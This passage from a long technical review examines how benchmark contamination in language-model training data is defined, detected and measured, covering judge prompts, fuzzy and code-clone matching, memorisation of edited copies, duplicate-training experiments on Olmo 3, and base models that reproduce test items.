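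Nobody knows which samples in the real data are contaminated, so the developers tested the pipeline on contamination they created. They altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, most of them at four strengths. Some alterations only added typos or changed capitalization, while others cropped the text, dropped words or placed the question among other questions. A language model other than the judge wrote paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. The developers then mixed the altered questions with unaltered ones from other benchmarks in the same fields.

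| Measure | Altered Terminal-Bench questions found | Altered GPQA questions found | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.85 | 61.2% | 47.4% | 0 of 12,763 |
| LLM judge, severity of 3 or more | 87.5% | 79.1% | 1 of 12,763 |

The n-gram signal alone found about a quarter. All the signals together found 97.2% of the Terminal-Bench paraphrases and 93.2% of the GPQA ones, but did worse on translations of GPQA questions (79.4%) and on versions with many words missing (67.1% and 55.3%). Some of the misses should hardly count as errors, because a heavily cropped or abstracted question may no longer identify its source.

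The near-absence of false positives in Nvidia's test is less impressive than it looks, because the distractors shared a field with the benchmark but not a template. The test therefore contained few if any problems of the kind that caused most of the false positives in mathematics. A cosine cut-off of 0.85 flagged none of the 12,763 other questions, whereas with the same cut-off and embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B), 72% of the pairs that Xin's policy flagged in the held-out data were harmless.

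The pipeline can also miss contaminated samples before they reach the judge. A sample stays in the training data if it falls outside the shortlist or below both cut-offs, even if it is an obvious copy. If a question has hundreds of copies, some may not make the shortlist. And since the pipeline compares only problem statements, it misses samples that leak an answer without the question.

### The prompt as the definition

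When a judge makes the final decision, what counts as contamination depends on its instructions. Nvidia's prompt instructs the judge to assess whether training on the sample would give an unfair advantage on the benchmark question, and provides six labels. The examples here use the muffin item.

| Label | Contamination? | What the judge looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Yes | The same question with minor edits at most | The item with a misprint |
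| Paraphrase | Yes | The same specific problem in other words | The baker who sells two dozen before noon |
| Answer leakage | Yes | Solving the training problem yields the item's answer | The bakery's sales over seven such days |
| Method leakage | Yes | The same method, with other numbers or surface details | The item with 36 in place of 24 |
| Style overlap | No | Only the topic or format in common | A different sum about a shop |
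| No contamination | No | No relation beyond coincidence | A question about volcanoes |

The judge also rates severity from 0 to 4, and a sample is removed only if it has a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or 4. Phrases such as "minor edits" and "surface details" now largely determine the threshold. The muffin problem with a new number fits two labels, because changing one number is both a minor edit to the text and a change of numeric value. Both labels count as contamination, so removal depends on the severity rating. The prompt defines only the ends of the scale, 0 for harmless and 4 for samples that must be removed, so the judge has to decide what counts as a 3.

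Other developers' judge prompts would lead to different verdicts on the same pair. Yang's judge would remove the altered muffin problem because its instructions count a "numeric variation" as a close duplicate. Xin's best policy used a judge with a separate label for variants, and it keeps samples with that label. *IronLLM* sends pairs with a cosine above 0.8 to an LLM judge and then to a person, and requires both the meaning and the evaluation target to match. In the altered problem, the quantity to find is the same but the answer is different, so that wording could support either verdict. Xin's policy may therefore have kept some of the 20,671 samples that Nvidia removed, and the 6.0% figure can't be compared directly with a rate from a pipeline with a narrower prompt.

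A definition of contamination written as a prompt can include criteria that cosine similarity doesn't measure, such as whether one problem contains another. Readers can also read the definition and disagree with it. The prompt doesn't need recalibrating when a developer changes embedding models, provided the first stage still retrieves a broad enough set of candidates.

The disadvantage is that prompts can't be compared in the way that thresholds can. Lowering a cosine cut-off only adds pairs, so every pair flagged at 0.90 is also flagged at 0.80. Rewriting a prompt, or giving the same prompt to a newer model, may add some pairs and drop others. Other teams can check a contamination rate from a judge only if the developers publish the prompt, the judge's name and preferably the individual verdicts. Yang released the verdict on every pair. Nvidia published its full prompt and named its judge,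 Claude Opus 4.6, so other teams can repeat the procedure for as long as Anthropic keeps that model available.

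## How much verbatim matching misses, and what it does to scores

Estimates of how much contamination a verbatim search misses range from about a tenth to many times the amount it finds. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a match. A missed match matters only if it changes a score. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark had effects on accuracy ranging from a 22-point gain to a 9-point loss.

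### Copies with a few words changed

The smallest step away from exact matching is to let a few words differ. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a program that searches more than a trillion tokens this way in under a third of a second. The program represents each word as a vector and looks for passages whose words are similar to the query's, in the same order. A passage can also match with a word added or missing, with a penalty that is small for words like "the". The score depends mostly on the similarity of the worst-matching word. For example, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 against "gold medal" because the cosine similarity of "bronze" and "gold" is 0.63.

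One study compared 2,564 items from seven benchmarks with FineWeb-Edu, using the same kind of score as *Infini-gram mini*. An item counted as dirty if at least 80% of the ten-token runs in its question had a match in the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 items, or 13.2%. Allowing matches with a similarity of 0.6 or more flagged another 36, or 1.4%.

The researchers read all 36 and sorted them into three groups. The table counts their labels by benchmark.

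| Benchmark | Semantic contamination | Same template, other values | False match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| MATH | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 18 | 11 | 7 |

Yoneda and colleagues count the first two groups as contamination, which gives a precision of 29/36, or 81%. Anyone who agrees with Xin that a changed instance is legitimate practice would count only 18 of the 36 as contamination, none of them from MATH or GSM8K.

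Even with so few pairs, the labels are hard to apply consistently. The item "What is 123 / 8?" matched a page about 163/4, and the researchers labelled the pair as the same template. Another item, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55, matched a worked example for 30 and 56, but they labelled that pair a false match.

Most of the "semantic" matches differ from the item by a comma or a word or two, such as "What do we call" instead of "What do you call". One match is a passage about Kennewick Man, an ancient skeleton found in the United States, that names the same law as the MMLU item but isn't a version of the question.

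The extra 1.4% therefore mostly measures how much exact matching misses because of small edits. It is a poor measure of missed paraphrases, because the program compares texts word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States". The program would probably also miss the muffin paraphrase, which reorders the sentence and replaces "24" with "two dozen".

### The same code under other names

Renaming every variable in a function changes its text but not what it does. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, therefore compared programs by structure as well as wording. They searched the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code, for the benchmarks' reference solutions, not their questions.

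Their program moved a window the length of the solution through each file, one character at a time, and scored every position by edit distance. They then ran the 500 closest matches for each item through Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' code. Dolos compares syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its spacing or names. The final score is the higher of the edit-distance and Dolos scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

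Edit distance and structural comparison each catch copies that the other misses. One benchmark function checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. A function in the Stack that applies the same test to a graph scored 79 by edit distance and 93 by structure. Another benchmark solution appeared in the Stack almost unchanged, but with most of its lines turned into comments. It scored 91 by edit distance and 0 by structure, because Dolos, the tool that computes the structural score, ignores comments.

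In the Pile, 3.6% of MBPP solutions and 12.2% of HumanEval solutions had a match with a score of 100. In the Stack, the figures were 20.8% and 18.9%, although its makers had already removed text that matched either benchmark.

A score of 100 doesn't guarantee that two programs do the same thing. The solution for finding the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, matched `b << 1`, which doubles a number. A function that counts the positive numbers in a list matched one that counts the nines. Some solutions are also so short that a match means little. The reference answer to "find the closest smaller number than n" is `n - 1`, which occurs in all sorts of programs. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, got that item wrong although its training data contained at least ten perfect matches, none of which connected the expression with the question.

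Riddell and colleagues then removed matched items from the benchmarks and recalculated the scores. The table gives the results for the largest StarCoderBase model on HumanEval.

| Items removed | Share of HumanEval removed | Score on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.5% |
| Similarity of 100 | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Similarity above 90 | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Similarity above 80 | 63.4% | 20.0% |

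As the threshold is lowered, the score falls and then rises. These percentages imply that the model solved 20 of the 31 items with a perfect match and 15 of the 34 with a best match between 90 and 100. It solved only 3 of the 39 with a best match between 80 and 90, a lower rate than the 12 of 60 it solved with no match above 80. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 therefore mainly removed items that the model got wrong. Depending on the threshold, a developer could report a decontaminated score of 23%, 15% or 20%.

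OpenAI suspected that PIQA's flagged items were simply easier, but a comparison of two models makes that explanation unlikely for MBPP. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 items with a perfect match in the Stack and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 items, compared with 19.6% of the whole benchmark. The Pile contains perfect matches for only two of the 104, so these items seem to have been easier only for the model trained on the solutions. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 items with a perfect match in the Pile also have one in the Stack.

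The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest. Comparing models with different training corpora is still one of the better ways to separate exposure from difficulty, and it doesn't require retraining.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used a much looser definition, counting a training text as a duplicate of a benchmark item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. They searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which contains about 2 million worked examples, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

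They compared each benchmark item with five datasets and, in each dataset, selected the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to the item. From these they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 for Gemini 3 Flash to judge. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted.

Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among its closest 100 matches in each dataset. For Codeforces, the share was 75.9%. When the judge checked only the closest match, the shares fell to about 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for Codeforces. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The search found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries, whose closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

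The share of pairs that were true duplicates by this loose standard rose with cosine similarity. It was below 1% for pairs under about 0.35, climbed quickly between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8, so at least 15% of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The first judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem included the benchmark item as a special case, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. In every category, it accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers considered non-duplicates.

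Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. This is reasonable for the number of duplicate pairs, since the search covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted. It is less certain for the share of Codeforces problems affected, because one wrongly accepted pair is enough to flag a problem. With 100 matches from each of five datasets for 468 problems, the judge assessed up to 234,000 pairs, of which 1,150 (about 0.5%) were confirmed as duplicates.

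If the two judges together had wrongly accepted just one pair in 500, about 470 of the 1,150 would be false. The first judge made no mistakes on the 23 unrelated Codeforces pairs in the validation sample, but 23 is too few to rule out an error rate that low. The MBPP result is more secure because about 40% of the MBPP pairs drawn at random from the top 0.1% were duplicates, far too many for the judge's errors to explain.

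The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's puzzles, but 70% or more of those with grids of four by four or larger. Olmo's score rose by 4.5 points during reinforcement learning. It rose by 10.4 points, from 18% to 28.4%, during the previous stage, in whose data the researchers found no duplicates. The copies can therefore account for less than a third of the improvement over the two stages.

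### What standard filters catch

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested developers' published decontamination rules and a few common alternatives on the confirmed duplicate pairs. The table shows the share of pairs each rule would have removed.

| Rule | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
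| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with a 13-gram test | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All rules combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single rule removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, but many were pairs that a verbatim rule couldn't be expected to find. In 63.2% of the Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. A developer who doesn't regard such problems as contamination would not count them as misses.

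The filters do better on Codeforces, though still poorly, under a narrower definition that counts only copies, paraphrases and translations. About 312 of the 1,150 pairs fit this definition. GPT-4's rule removed 75 pairs in total, so it caught at most 24% of the 312. All the rules together caught at most 40%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed the most obvious copies and made the rules look weaker than they are.

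The rules did badly on MBPP under any definition. Copies, paraphrases and translations made up about 30% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers classified, yet all the rules combined removed fewer than 1% of the pairs. MBPP's tasks are usually one sentence long, and many are too short to contain a 13-gram.

The percentages for each kind of duplicate are shares of pairs, so they don't show how many benchmark items would remain contaminated under a narrower rule. If each of the 312 pairs that meet that rule involved a different problem, up to 67% of Codeforces would still count as contaminated, compared with 75.9% under the loose definition. The share could be very small if the pairs were concentrated on a few famous problems.

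Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that researchers release a small open model for detecting duplicate problems, which developers could use as a filter. They trained two such models on their judge's labels. The models' outputs matched the judge's labels on 95% of held-out Codeforces pairs and 97% of MBPP pairs. However, a quarter of those pairs were duplicates, compared with only 0.5% of the Codeforces matches in the search. At that lower rate, with the same error rates, about two thirds of the pairs flagged by the Codeforces model would not be duplicates.

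### How much of an edited copy a model remembers

Text that a filter misses does not necessarily affect the model. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how strongly models memorise a passage when they train on altered versions of it. They generated 100-token passages and continued training four small models on data that included only some of them. They then tested how reliably each model's output probabilities distinguished the included passages from the excluded ones.

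They repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies, which let them express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction, ρ (rho), of the effect of an exact one. This fraction is 1 if an altered copy contributes as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and 0 if it contributes nothing.

| Altered copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20-token run | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model |
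| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the model |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Seven evenly spaced changes are enough to break every 13-gram in a 100-token passage, so a 13-gram rule would find no match. The changed passage would probably still have more than half the effect of an exact copy.

Paraphrases had a much smaller effect, most of which seems to come from the words they kept. GPT-4o's paraphrases changed the text least and had the greatest effect. Replacing 15 tokens at random badly damages the meaning but still gave a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models mainly memorise specific tokens rather than their meaning, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

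Edited copies can also be very common. The researchers took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They scanned 5% of the corpus and estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. The researchers chose passages that were already repeated many times, so the estimate doesn't apply to a typical benchmark item.

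Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases had a weak effect, but they tested whether a model recognises a particular string of tokens, and their artificial passages had no question to answer. Yang and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and found that training on reworded test sets raised MMLU scores by about 30 points. The two results are compatible because a model can learn from a paraphrase that the answer is 36 without getting better at recognising the original wording. Edit distance is therefore a sensible basis for a rule against verbatim recall, but it can miss text that reveals answers.

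### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original items in both halves. If the model had only memorised answers, its score should rise only on the duplicated half. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a related field. Scores there should rise if the model had learned a more general skill. The controls were TrueDetective, a set of mystery stories, for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

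The researchers wrote the semantic duplicates themselves, with help from language models. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts, so they generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the solution. They altered ZebraLogic puzzles by paraphrasing them, shuffling the clues, or replacing one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and produced new Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the worked reasoning for the training examples.

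The table shows accuracy in percent. Where the model did not train on duplicates, there is only one score for the benchmark.

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | |
| No extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
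| **ZebraLogic** | | | |
| No extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Shuffled, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | Not tested |
| **MBPP** | | | |
| No extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
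| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on either kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on the half of the items that had been duplicated and on the clean half. The model therefore gained nothing measurable from having seen a particular mystery. This is a serious problem for estimating contamination by comparing scores on the full benchmark and its clean subset. After training on exact copies of half the items, the model scored 87.6% on the full benchmark and 87.3% on the clean half, so the comparison puts the gain from contamination at 0.3 points, when training actually raised the score by more than 21.

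Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" when it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the MuSR gain is shallow is weak. Olmo's score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed at about 28%, but guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement. Some of the MuSR gain came from imitating a better reasoner. In a shorter run on exact copies, accuracy reached 87.1% with Claude's reasoning and 82.5% with reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model.

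The researchers take the results for similar texts as evidence that duplication causes the gains and that a shared topic isn't enough to produce them. This is a fairly weak test for MuSR, because Olmo's post-training data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, and even the closest texts gave the model little relevant practice. A better comparison would train the model on new mysteries generated from unrelated trees of facts.

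On ZebraLogic, only training on exact copies clearly improved accuracy. Most of the semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and those with all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that these puzzles, and Claude's reasoning about them, were too different from the originals. The puzzles would count as contamination under any definition based on equivalent content, even though training on them lowered the score. The experiment is also confounded because Olmo had already trained on copies of about half the benchmark. ARC-Challenge is a weak control because it consists of science questions, and there is no strong reason to expect training on logic puzzles to help with those.

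MBPP is the only benchmark where exact copies appeared to cause memorisation, raising accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 8.7 and 7.2 points on those halves, and by 11.7 on HumanEval. Standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the HumanEval gain suggests a real improvement in programming. The duplicates may have been good teaching material, since their solutions were varied and had a comment explaining each line.

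### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these experiments used, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from their corpus search. Since about 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates, they calculated that 4 in 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001) duplicate any given MBPP item.

They then tested this rate on MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in one half of the benchmark. They trained three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, for ten passes through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent after training.

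| Model | Half of MuSR | Before training | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

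Adding semantic duplicates of half the benchmark to the training data raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, compared with training on ordinary examples alone. Exact copies gave the two Qwen models near-perfect scores on the copied half, but on the other half they helped no more than semantic duplicates did, within the margin of error.

The Olmo result is the least stable. After five passes, the semantic duplicates had made no difference to scores on the other half. Part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen3.5 model, by contrast, already showed a gain of 12.6 points after five passes.

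Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50%, and all three models started close to that. The duplicates probably taught them how to approach this kind of puzzle, which the ordinary examples did not include. For the other half of the benchmark, the added texts were new mysteries from the same generator rather than duplicates of the test items. The rise of 10 to 11 points therefore came from practice on the benchmark's type of problem.

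The rate may not be reliable for MuSR, since the search found no natural duplicates of its items. MBPP's elementary tasks are common wherever people teach programming. Only about 0.5% of the Codeforces matches that the judge checked were duplicates, so the same calculation would give a rate of roughly 5 in a million, about 80 times lower.

The rate also applies to each item separately. At 4 in 10,000 per task, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test tasks would make up about 10% of all training texts if each text duplicated only one task, but many probably duplicate several. In the MuSR experiment, each duplicate was of only one mystery, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. Few real corpora would contain so much of one narrow kind of puzzle.

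Other differences could make the effect larger in commercial models. Their developers now generate reworded problems on purpose, and their corpora are bigger than Olmo's, so they may contain more duplicates of some benchmarks. The Qwen results suggest that in such a case, an evaluator who found and discarded all 125 duplicated mysteries could still report a score 10 or 11 points higher than the model would have earned without training on the duplicates.

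## Defining contamination by what the model does

Some researchers define contamination by how the model behaves instead of by what its training corpus contains. They check whether a high score carries over to similar tests, or whether the model can write out test items that aren't in its prompt. Outsiders can run both checks without seeing the corpus.

### Scores that don't carry over

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination in *ConStat* as artificially inflated benchmark performance that doesn't generalise, whatever the cause. In their view, corpus-based definitions miss the main question, which is whether the score predicts performance elsewhere. Web-scale corpora also contain examples of almost every task, so it is unclear where contamination begins. And a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best can inflate the score without training on any test items.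 *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives recommendations for benchmark design, applies this last point to the whole field. If researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, those techniques gradually become overfitted to it, which in effect contaminates the benchmark.

Ideally, an evaluator would compare the model with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. *When Benchmarks Leak* uses this comparison to define inflation as a higher score than the clean model would get on the same test. Such clean models rarely exist outside experiments, so Dekoninck and colleagues use a second benchmark and a group of other models instead.

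Let S_D(M) be model M's score on the benchmark D, and S_R(M) its score on a similar reference benchmark R. One may be harder than the other, so the raw difference shows little. Let F_D(x) and F_R(x) be the shares of reference models that score x or lower on each. The correction function

H(x) = F_D⁻¹(F_R(x))

takes a score on R, finds its percentile among the reference models, and returns the score at the same percentile on D. The model is δ-contaminated on D with respect to R if

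S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ.

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve for H using 20 reference models, plus one that guesses at random. They then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models and the items to get a p-value for the hypothesis that the true inflation is no greater than δ, which they set to 0.

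The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of contamination the test can find.

| Kind | Reference benchmark | Example of a contaminated model |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items in other words | Solves the muffin item but not the paraphrase about the baker |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same kind | Solves both of those but not a new sum about a shop |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | Solves new sums in the style of GSM8K but not those in MathQA |

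The choice of comparison data matters as much as the threshold does in an overlap definition. Training Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR also raised its score on the other half, so comparing its benchmark score with its score on new MuSR mysteries would show almost no inflation. Only a comparison with a different benchmark could reveal any.

To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned small models on benchmark items or reworded versions of them. The sample-specific test detected contamination in 98.4% of the 61 usable models. The best rival method detected it in 70.5%, even though the researchers had tuned that method on items they knew to be clean. The estimated inflation also closely matched the score gap between the half of each benchmark they trained on and the other half (r² = 0.94). That gap leaves out any gain that spreads to the untrained half, so the check doesn't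 show that the method measures the whole effect of training on test items.

Dekoninck and colleagues audited models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are historical. None of the reference models failed on reworded items. On new items of the same kind, the estimated inflation was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 6.6 for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge, and 3.4 for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. Three 7B models at the top of a public leaderboard showed more than 10 points of benchmark-specific inflation on each of three benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect selection as the cause, since people had submitted thousands of models and often chose settings by benchmark score.

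The largest effect they reported for a reference model was 36 points, for Microsoft's Phi-2 on GSM8K compared with MathQA. They doubt that a leak caused it. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required an immediate choice between options, a format that puts a small model trained to reason at a disadvantage.

### Training on the test task

Benchmark scores can rise substantially even when the training corpus contains no test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test tasks during training. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining corpus and choosing the data mixture by its effect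 on benchmark scores.

One study compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this, they found no significant difference between newer and older models. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21.

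The newer models seem to have done better on MMLU because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more. In ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the evaluator usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no advantage on these tests until the researchers presented the same items as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the options. Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation, because the items were the same in both formats.

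The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had learned real mathematical skill in pretraining, the fine-tuning could have closed the gap by teaching the older models the same skill.

*ConStat*'s definition would classify these models differently depending on the reference benchmark. If the reference were another multiple-choice test, the newer models would probably appear uncontaminated on MMLU. If it were MMLU without the answer options, their MMLU scores would look inflated, although the questions are identical. Angulo and colleagues discuss a related case where the items are new but their pattern is so common in training that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. They regard this as a failure of the test to measure what it is supposed to measure, not as a problem of data hygiene.

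### Models that write out test items

A model's output can be more direct evidence of leaked items than its score. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, distinguish "benchleaking", in which a benchmark's own test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for the benchmark without using its test items, for instance by generating similar examples. They treat a lower score on altered or new items as a sign of benchmaxxing. To establish benchleaking, they check whether the model exactly reproduces test items that were not in the prompt.

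Their evidence about fine-tuned agents is mostly of the weaker kind. On 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, and there is no way to correct for that without reference models.

They also checked whether Kimi-K3.1-Pro would mention grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. It did so while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. When they asked it to list its instructions in a four-part harmony task, it gave the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. But harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so a capable model might state them without having seen the test.

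The evidence about base models is much stronger. Qin and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they gave the models a few solved examples followed by a test question, and turned off the settings that normally end the output after the answer. Some of the models then wrote out other test items. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched test items completely. It also reproduced a HumanEval problem, including the original misspelling "examble".

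Under the strict rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model's output contains the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. For programming tasks, the answer is the benchmark's reference code. The comparison ignores only capitalization and spacing, so a paraphrase or a different correct program doesn't count. The appendices also give results for two looser rules, one that requires only the question and one that also requires any options or accompanying text. The table shows the percentage of items that count as leaked under each rule.

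| Benchmark | Model | Question | Question and options or text | Answer as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| HumanEval+ | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 98.8 | 98.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 22.0 | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 89.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| MBPP | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 25.4 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| DROP | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 12.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

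HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but tests the answers more thoroughly, and its reference code can differ. Where it does, a model that has memorised HumanEval's code fails the strict rule on HumanEval+. ERNIE can write out almost every HumanEval+ question and, in most cases, HumanEval's solution to it, but the 6.1% figure alone would make HumanEval+ seem a fairly safe test for the model.

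### Marking leaked items wrong

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each benchmark score, counting every leaked item as wrong but keeping it in the total. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Strict rule | Question and options or text | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 62.94 | 60.93 |
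| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.87 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 77.20 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.97 | 74.45 |

ERNIE drops from first to last under all three rules, but the size of its loss ranges from 16.6 to 24.2 points depending on the rule.

The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for leaked items, even those the model could have solved anyway, so it doesn't estimate what a clean model would have scored. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, yet the model correctly answered 71 of the 73 items with no detected leak (97%), and DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% with no detected leaks. Leakage may therefore have added only a few points to ERNIE's score, although the adjustment removes 84. However, some of the 73 items may have leaked undetected.

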